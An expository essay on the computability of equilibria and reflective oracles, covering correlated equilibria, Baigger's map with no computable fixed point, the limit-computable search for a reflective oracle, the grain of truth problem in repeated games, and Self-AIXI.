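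The proof turns a hard game into a new game with many players, each of whom chooses a sequence of t combinations of actions from the old game. In each of t rounds, a filter removes a fixed share of the remaining weight, starting with the combinations whose actions do worst against the current average play. A player gets 1 if the filter never touches their sequence, and 0 otherwise. Since little weight remains after t rounds, the average payoff is close to 0. If the average play in every round were far from an equilibrium of the old game, any player could almost surely avoid the filter by picking the best combination each time, and would gain almost 1. That can't happen in an ε-equilibrium, so the average play in some round must be an approximate equilibrium of the old game.

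In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT, which would refute the older exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues explain that these algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which the hypothesis for PPAD already allows. The lower bounds for equilibria therefore still hold under that hypothesis, which remains unproved.

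### Correlated equilibria

If the players can coordinate through a mediator, the problem becomes much easier. The mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The distribution q of these combinations is a correlated equilibrium if nobody expects to gain by disobeying. For every player i and every pair of actions a and b, this means that

Σ q(a, s) · (uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)) ≥ 0,

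where the sum runs over all combinations s of the other players' actions. These conditions are linear in q. A Nash equilibrium must also make the players' actions independent, which is not a linear condition.

In Matching Pennies, write HT for the outcome in which Even shows heads and Odd shows tails, and so on. If the mediator tells Even to show heads, Even obeys only if HH is at least as likely as HT. The other three conditions are similar, and together they give

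q(HH) ≥ q(HT) ≥ q(TT) ≥ q(TH) ≥ q(HH).

The outcomes appear in the order in which best responses cycle through them. All four probabilities must therefore be 1/4, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so Nash's theorem shows that correlated equilibria exist. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved that they exist without using a fixed-point theorem, relying instead on linear programming duality. Their argument amounts to a zero-sum game between the mediator, who picks a combination of actions, and a critic, who picks a player i and two actions a and b. If i plays a in the mediator's combination, the critic pays the mediator whatever i would lose by switching to b, or collects whatever i would gain. Otherwise neither pays. A correlated equilibrium is a mixed strategy for the mediator that at least breaks even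 on average, whatever the critic picks.

By the minimax theorem, which follows from duality, such a strategy exists if the mediator can break even whenever it knows the critic's mixed strategy in advance. We treat the critic's probabilities as the rates at which each player switches from one action to another. Each player has a distribution over actions that this switching leaves unchanged, and the mediator draws the players' actions independently from these distributions. Switching then changes nobody's expected payoff, so the payments average zero. Each unchanged distribution is itself a fixed point, but of a linear map, so we can find it by solving linear equations.

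A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2011) gives a polynomial-time method for many games whose description is much shorter than the table.

Finding a correlated equilibrium becomes hard again if we limit the mediator's freedom. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard when the players' strategies must satisfy additional constraints. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) proves that it is also hard when the mediator may use only a limited number of strategy combinations. In the games constructed for the proof, this limit allows so little correlation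 that the players' separate strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Correlated oracles

Jessica Taylor's *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* applies the same idea to a finite set of machines that always halt. Each machine outputs a question about which of several options has the highest expected value. The oracle's answers are drawn jointly at random, and each must be correct conditional on the oracle having given it. No question may depend on its own answer.

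Taylor uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that such random oracles exist, by looking for one whose answers are independent. Hart and Schmeidler's argument also applies here and avoids the fixed-point theorem, because each machine is in effect a player whose actions are the possible answers, and the conditions on the random oracle are those of a correlated equilibrium. The linear program has a variable for every combination of answers, which is too many for a large set of machines. Taylor conjectures that a program can still find approximate solutions in polynomial time.

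The valid random oracles form a convex set, and this can remove the jumps that equilibria make when a game changes. In a game where two players each get 1 for matching and a bonus of c for choosing high, the Nash equilibrium has to jump as c rises. A mediator can instead, with probability (1 + c)/2, tell both players to choose high, and otherwise tell both to choose low. This is a correlated equilibrium for every c from −1 to 1, and it changes continuously with c.

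A follow-up post, *finding reflective oracle distributions using a kakutani map*, considers questions that depend continuously on some parameters. It proves that the set of valid random oracles is non-empty and convex for every choice of parameters, and that the correspondence from parameters to these sets has a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem requires these properties, so a further fixed-point argument can use the correspondence. The post suggests that players might then be able to reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium. Ordinary reflective oracles don't allow this, because the self-confirming machine's only solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1, which don't form a convex set.

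### Computable maps without computable fixed points

The obstacle so far has been time. If a finite game has rational payoffs, its equilibria are the solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities, and a program with enough time can compute one to any precision. For some continuous maps, no program can compute a fixed point to arbitrary precision, however long it runs. A point is computable if a program can calculate its coordinates to any precision. In 1963 V. P. Orevkov constructed a computable map on the computable points of a square that moves every one of them. In 1985 G. Baigger constructed a computable continuous map of the whole square to itself that has no computable fixed point.

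The construction of such a map starts by running all programs side by side. Whenever the nth program produces a good enough approximation to a number between 0 and 1, we mark an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ around it. These intervals cover every computable number between 0 and 1, but their total length is at most 1/2, so they miss many other numbers. We then extend each interval to a vertical strip and a horizontal strip across the square, so that every computable point lies in some strip.

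We define the map one strip at a time. It moves every point in the strips, but by smaller and smaller amounts in later strips, so that it can leave all the remaining points fixed and still be continuous. If a new strip has to connect two places where the map already moves points in different directions, we turn the direction gradually from one end of the strip to the other. The only fixed points are the points outside all the strips, and neither coordinate of any of these points is computable. This construction fails on a segment, because the map can move points only left or right and can't change from one to the other without leaving some point fixed.

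A program can still find approximate fixed points of Baigger's map by following Sperner's walk. But the points found at different levels of precision may be far apart, and no program can select a sequence of them that converges at a known rate.

A program can, however, approach a fixed point in the limit. It divides the square into smaller and smaller squares, discards a square once it has verified that the map moves every point in it, and guesses the first square that is left. At each size the guess changes only finitely many times, but the program can't determine whether a given change is the last. The fixed point is therefore limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses converge to it, with no known bound on the error at any stage.

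### Searching for a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues use a similar search to show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. They list all queries in a fixed order. A k-partial oracle assigns to each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1, as a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ k-partial oracles, which is 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3.

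To check a k-partial oracle, we run the machine in each of the first k queries for at most k steps. If the machine calls the oracle on a query later in the list, we stop it without an output. If it calls the oracle on one of the first k queries, and the guess for that query is y, we answer 1 with probability max(0, y − 2⁻ᵏ), answer 0 with probability max(0, 1 − y − 2⁻ᵏ), and otherwise stop the machine without an output. These short runs can therefore only underestimate how often the machine returns 0 or 1.

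The partial oracle passes if its guesses agree with the short runs. For a query (M, p), the guess must be 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. The check is finite because it covers finitely many machines and finitely many sequences of coin tosses and answers.

A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if it changes each of the first k guesses by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The changes to each of these guesses from level k onwards add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the guesses converge along any infinite chain of extensions. The search starts with a 1-partial oracle, extends it to a 2-partial oracle that passes the check, and continues level by level. When no extension passes, it goes back a level and tries a different partial oracle.

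For example, suppose that the liar machine with threshold 1/2 comes first in the list and needs 20 steps to return its output. Up to k = 19 its runs are too short to produce output, so they don't restrict the guess, and a search that tries small numbers first will guess 0 every time. From k = 20 onwards, the check accepts only guesses within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/2, and the search can't get there from 0 in one step. It has to go back to k = 2 and change the guess there to 1/4. It must then raise the guess by the largest permitted amount at each level, to 3/8, 7/16 and so on. These guesses converge to 1/2, the only correct answer for this machine.

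Wyeth and colleagues revise the search in two ways. One is to subtract 2⁻ᵏ from the probabilities in the short runs, where the 2016 version subtracted only 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The proof requires that these probabilities never fall as k increases, and with the smaller subtraction they can. For example, the rules allow a guess to go from 1/2 at k = 1 to 1/4 at k = 2, and a machine would then receive the answer 1 with probability 1/4 at k = 1 but 1/8 at k = 2. Subtracting 2⁻ᵏ makes the probability zero both times, and in general it never falls.

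The second revision makes the search work for machines with more than two outputs. For each machine and output, the guesses may not increase as the threshold rises, and at most one guess may be something other than 0 or 1. Each output has a highest threshold with guess 1 and a lowest threshold with guess 0. Over all of a machine's outputs, the highest thresholds must add up to at most 1, and the lowest thresholds must add up to at least 1. In the limit, these conditions give each output a single cutoff, and each machine's cutoffs add up to 1.

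### Why the search settles

The search constructs an oracle step by step, but the proof that it never runs out of options relies on the existence theorem. The theorem guarantees a reflective oracle, and for each k we can round that oracle's answers to the first k queries to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Each resulting partial oracle passes the check and extends the one before, so there is an infinite chain for the search to find. Nash's theorem would also be enough. The finite games built from longer and longer lists of queries give chains of every finite length, and because there are finitely many choices at each level, there must also be an infinite chain.

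The search permanently leaves a partial oracle only after trying all of that oracle's extensions. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search's choice at that level changes only finitely many times. The limit of these final choices is a reflective oracle. If M returns 1 with probability above p when it uses the limit, then its short runs also return 1 with probability above p once k is large enough, and from then on the check requires the guess 1. The argument for 0 is the same.

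While the program is running, however, there is no way to tell whether its current choice is final, because a dead end is ruled out only after the program has exhausted it, which can take arbitrarily long. We can stop the program at any point and read its guesses, but we won't know how good they are. Wyeth and colleagues nonetheless call the result surprising, because nothing in the original existence proof indicated a limit on how uncomputable a reflective oracle might be. The result also implies, as Leike and colleagues show, that a game with many moves has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in limit-computable strategies if its rules are computable and the players know each other's programs.

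### What no program can compute

No search method can compute a reflective oracle. If a program could calculate the oracle's probabilities to any precision, a liar machine could use the calculated probability in place of the oracle's random answer. This leads to the same contradiction as in the proof that no single method decides halting with every reflective oracle.

Some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. Let Tₙ be a machine that stores the number n and loops forever. We can freely choose an oracle's answers about these machines, so for any set of whole numbers, some reflective oracle answers 1 to (Tₙ, 1/2) if n is in the set and 0 if it isn't. There are uncountably many sets but only countably many programs, so for most sets no program's guesses converge to the oracle's answers. Leike and colleagues' search therefore finds an unusually simple reflective oracle.

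Wyeth and colleagues ask what all reflective oracles have in common. Every computable probability distribution over infinite sequences can be computed with any reflective oracle, but they leave open whether any other distribution can be computed with all of them. A standard argument from computability theory suggests that none can. If one program computes a distribution correctly with every reflective oracle, an ordinary program can compute it without an oracle, by running the first program with all surviving partial oracles at once until the results agree to the desired precision. So if a distribution is not computable, every program fails to compute it with at least one reflective oracle. We can restrict the search to oracles with which the first program fails, then to those with which the second fails as well, and so on. At least one reflective oracle remains after all these restrictions,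 and no program can use it to compute the distribution.

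## Learning with a shared oracle

Agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium if they know each other's programs. Players usually lack this knowledge and have to learn from what the others do. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy an opponent might use. After every round, the player updates these probabilities and plays a best response to them. If all the players do this, each prior has to allow for opponents who are learning in the same way.

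### A grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every action and discounts later payoffs. Suppose every player's beliefs have a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, for every positive ε, play then almost surely becomes and remains ε-close to that of some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game.

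The grain of truth makes the players' predictions converge. If Even's prior gives Odd's true strategy a weight of 1/1000, then Even assigns every possible sequence of Odd's moves at least 1/1000 of its true probability. Even's total log loss over the whole infinite game can therefore exceed that of the true probabilities by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Once the predictions are nearly right, a best response to them is nearly a best response to the other players.

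Suitable priors are hard to find. We want a large class of strategies such that a player whose prior covers the whole class has a best response inside it. Small classes with this property exist for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Against any prior over these strategies, a best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect forever, which is again one of the strategies gₜ.

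Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. Suppose a patient player thinks the opponent is g₅ with probability 0.9 and tit-for-tat with probability 0.1. With the payoffs used earlier, the player should cooperate for four rounds, defect in round 5, and go back to cooperating if the opponent cooperated in round 5. No gₜ goes back to cooperating, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so this best response is outside the class.

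We could add the missing strategy to the class, but then the other player's prior has to cover it too. This changes the other player's best response, which may now be missing from the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says the class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to beliefs about it. Finding a large class of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

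### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class can have all of the following properties in games such as repeated Matching Pennies:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that always picks an action to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
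- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

The argument is roughly the same as the one for the liar machine. Even's best response has a corresponding deterministic strategy, and the class also contains a strategy for Odd that always shows the opposite side. Even should learn to predict Odd's strategy and win, but the deterministic strategy loses to it every time. The class of all computable strategies has the first three properties for a suitable prior, so it cannot have the fourth.

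The class of strategies that machines can compute with a fixed reflective oracle lacks the third property. Wyeth and colleagues list all the machines and consider a contrarian strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the tth machine would do after the moves so far, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is computed by some machine on the list, and in that machine's round it picks an action that the contrarian strategy never takes.

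Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, which now has probability zero. But if the players don't randomise, they can't both predict each other and respond optimally. Foster and Young concluded that the players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other and don't converge to equilibrium.

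Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only computable payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions worth exactly the same. Both results can hold because there are only countably many computable payoffs. If the players care only about the current round, only countably many payoffs can produce an exact tie, because a fixed prior gives one prediction after each finite history. A random real payoff is almost surely not one of them. The oracle can produce ties for every computable payoff, including those that differ only slightly from the original ones, but the theorem doesn't extend to typical real payoffs.

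### A class that contains its own best responses

We fix a reflective oracle O and let the class contain every strategy that a machine can compute with O. If a machine might not halt, O assigns the missing probability to the possible actions, so every machine yields a proper strategy. We can therefore list all the strategies by listing all the machines, even though no program can list exactly the machines that always halt.

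We next need a prior over the whole class, such as one that gives the kth machine a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. A machine with O can find each strategy's probabilities to any precision by binary search, so it can also compute the weighted average and sample from it. This average, which Wyeth and colleagues call ζ, is itself a strategy in the class.

The construction is harder for the weights used in Solomonoff induction, which favour short programs, because a program can only approximate these weights from below and they may add up to less than 1. The probability of the next action is a ratio, and approximating its denominator from below doesn't give a lower bound on the ratio. The solution is a machine Q that refers to itself. Let ζ be the strategy that O makes from Q, and write π(h) for the probability that a strategy π gives to the actions in a history h, given what the player observes. After h, Q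 returns action a with probability

Σ w(π) · π(ha) / ζ(h),

where the sum runs over the strategies π in the class and w(π) is the weight of π. Q finds ζ(h) by asking O about its own code, so it never has to run itself. Since ζ gives a at least the probability that Q does, multiplying by ζ(h) cancels the denominator:

ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w(π) · π(ha).

So ζ gives every history at least w(π) times the probability that π gives it, which is all that the grain of truth requires.

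Suppose Even believes that Odd plays ζ. A machine with O can calculate the expected discounted payoff of each of Even's actions to any precision and use an oracle query to choose between them, including when they are tied. Even's best response is therefore in the class. The same holds for Odd, so each player's prior gives positive weight to what the other does. Neither prior has to be adjusted to fit the other, because choosing O already solved the circular part of the problem.

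### Known games and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues combine this construction with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that if each player in a known repeated game with computable payoffs believes that the others play ζ, and responds optimally, play almost surely comes to resemble an ε-equilibrium. In Matching Pennies between players who care little about the future, each eventually shows heads about half the time. This randomness comes from the oracle's answers at exact ties. Optimal play doesn't require it, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but the deterministic best responses may be outside the class.

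The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues suggested that a reflective oracle could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it didn't explicitly construct the class of strategies or give a proof. It also said that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which isn't necessary. The revised paper corrects both points. The revised paper also no longer describes some probabilities as approximable from below with the oracle, because an oracle that answers randomly may lead to different approximations on each run. Instead, it requires a machine that returns each output with the right probability.

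Unknown games are harder, since a grain of truth no longer guarantees good play. Suppose a safe action gives a payoff of 0.5 in every round. A player believes that trying a risky action would make every payoff from then on 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The risky action has an expected payoff of only 0.1 per round, so a Bayesian player never tries it. If it would have made every payoff 1, the player never finds out, even though the prior gave that possibility a probability of 0.1.

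Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, acts optimally for it until the remaining discounted payoffs are small, and then draws again. In the example, each draw has a 10% chance of selecting the hopeful hypothesis, so the player almost surely tries the risky action at some point. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all players use Thompson sampling over the environments computable with O, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the game, or even that it has other players, since each treats the opponents as part of the environment. If O is limit-computable, so are these strategies. The priors must be computable with O and add up to 1, because otherwise a draw might fail to select any hypothesis.

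This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. If the risky action in fact destroys all later payoffs, a player who uses Thompson sampling will still almost surely try it. Every action then earns 0, so every action is a best response. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the same warning about exploration in general.

### Agents that predict themselves

A player can also be uncertain about their own future actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and coauthors proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions as it would anyone else's, instead of planning them. It then picks the current action that looks best given that prediction. Their analysis assumed that the agent's strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers when making predictions, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form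 such a class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the agent a single prior over "universes", programs that produce both its actions and its observations, so the agent's own action is evidence about the rest of the universe. A prior that favours short programs also favours universes whose agents resemble each other, because two agents that run the same 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. With a reflective oracle, the class of universes includes ones that contain several of these agents, so their beliefs have a grain of truth. The agents converge to a version of the subjective embedded equilibrium, which allows mutual cooperation between copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

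The convergence result requires the agents to plan over an unlimited horizon. Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead. Researchers hoped it would learn to predict its own one-step planning, so that its next choices would amount to two-step planning, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this does not work in general. For any fixed number of planning steps, there are a computable environment and a prior based on program length for which the agent never approaches a best response to its beliefs, even though those beliefs have a grain of truth.

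The paper also introduces the reflective universal inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. It answers queries about one particular mixture of all programs that use it, and its existence follows from another fixed-point argument. Programs that run forever add nothing arbitrary to its predictions. But each agent may make only a limited number of calls per action, and all agents must share one prior, whereas agents with a common reflective oracle can have different priors.

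### What the optimal predictor can learn

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* studies prediction without actions. Its predictor ξ belongs to the class of hypotheses that machines can compute with the oracle O. For each hypothesis in the class, ξ gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses can't compute the forecasts of such a predictor. With O they can, so the class includes any hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts.

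This helps with rules that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule. ξ learns it because the class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies ξ's forecasts on odd bits. ξ can do worse than this hypothesis by only a finite number of bits in total. The two differ only on the even bits, which the hypothesis predicts perfectly, so ξ's probability for the correct even bit must tend to 1.

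The paper also proves that a predictor's forecasts can be enough to compute every hypothesis in its class. The proof changes ξ's forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each new forecast stores one number, the probability p that some hypothesis gives to a 1 after some history. The new forecast is 1/3 + p/3, so p = 0.6 becomes about 0.533, and a program recovers p by multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1. No sequence begins with more than one of these histories, so the change reduces the probability of any sequence by at most a factor of 3, and the new predictor is still optimal. Its forecasts are enough to compute exactly the hypotheses in the class. It is an open question whether the unmodified ξ has this property.

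### The objection to a shared oracle

All these multiplayer results assume that the players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers about ties and about machines that run forever. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was attractive because it seemed to explain how players could learn to play an equilibrium without any prior agreement. If the players need a common oracle, they have already coordinated on one of many fixed points. Wyeth and colleagues concede this, calling the assumption critical and finding it hard to see how to justify it for people.

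Repeated Matching Pennies shows what can go wrong when players don't share an oracle. Suppose Even uses an oracle O to forecast Odd's next move from the earlier ones, and cares only about the current round. A reflective oracle can give any answer about machines that loop forever, so Odd can have a reflective oracle O′ that stores all of O's answers there. Odd can then work out Even's forecast in every round. Even shows the side it thinks more likely and Odd shows the other, so Even loses every round in which its forecast isn't exactly 50/50.

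*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, whether or not a machine with O can produce it. For example, if ξ gives heads a probability near 0.7 infinitely often, heads comes up in about 70% of those rounds. Suppose Even uses ξ. Odd never shows heads when Even's forecast is above 1/2, so forecasts well above 1/2 must eventually stop, and so must forecasts well below it. The forecasts therefore converge to 1/2, but except at exact ties they are always on the wrong side of it. Calibration is not a substitute for a grain of truth, which Even lacks because Odd's strategy is not computable with O.

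Wyeth and colleagues offer some partial defences. An agent that predicts itself can reasonably use one oracle for itself and its environment, since nobody else has to agree on it. The environment doesn't need to use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class, which includes every computable environment. These defences answer the objection for a single agent and for opponents who follow computable strategies, but not for two players who both use oracles to reason about each other, which is the case the grain of truth problem is about.

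They also suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of one mind might share an oracle. A common culture can plausibly lead Ann and Bob to choose high in HiLo. But a reflective oracle answers infinitely many queries, most of which no one has ever considered, and ζ depends on the answers about every machine. A small disagreement about an obscure machine can shift a prediction slightly and turn an exact tie into a strict preference.

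A better version of this defence uses the search for a limit-computable oracle. A finite program can generate the infinite list of queries and carry out the search. That program determines a single oracle, so players could agree on all the answers by agreeing on one program. Copies of the same software might do so without negotiation. But players would still have to agree on which program to use, and they could only use its current guesses. Two players who stop the search at different times may have different guesses, and neither can tell how far these are from the final answers.
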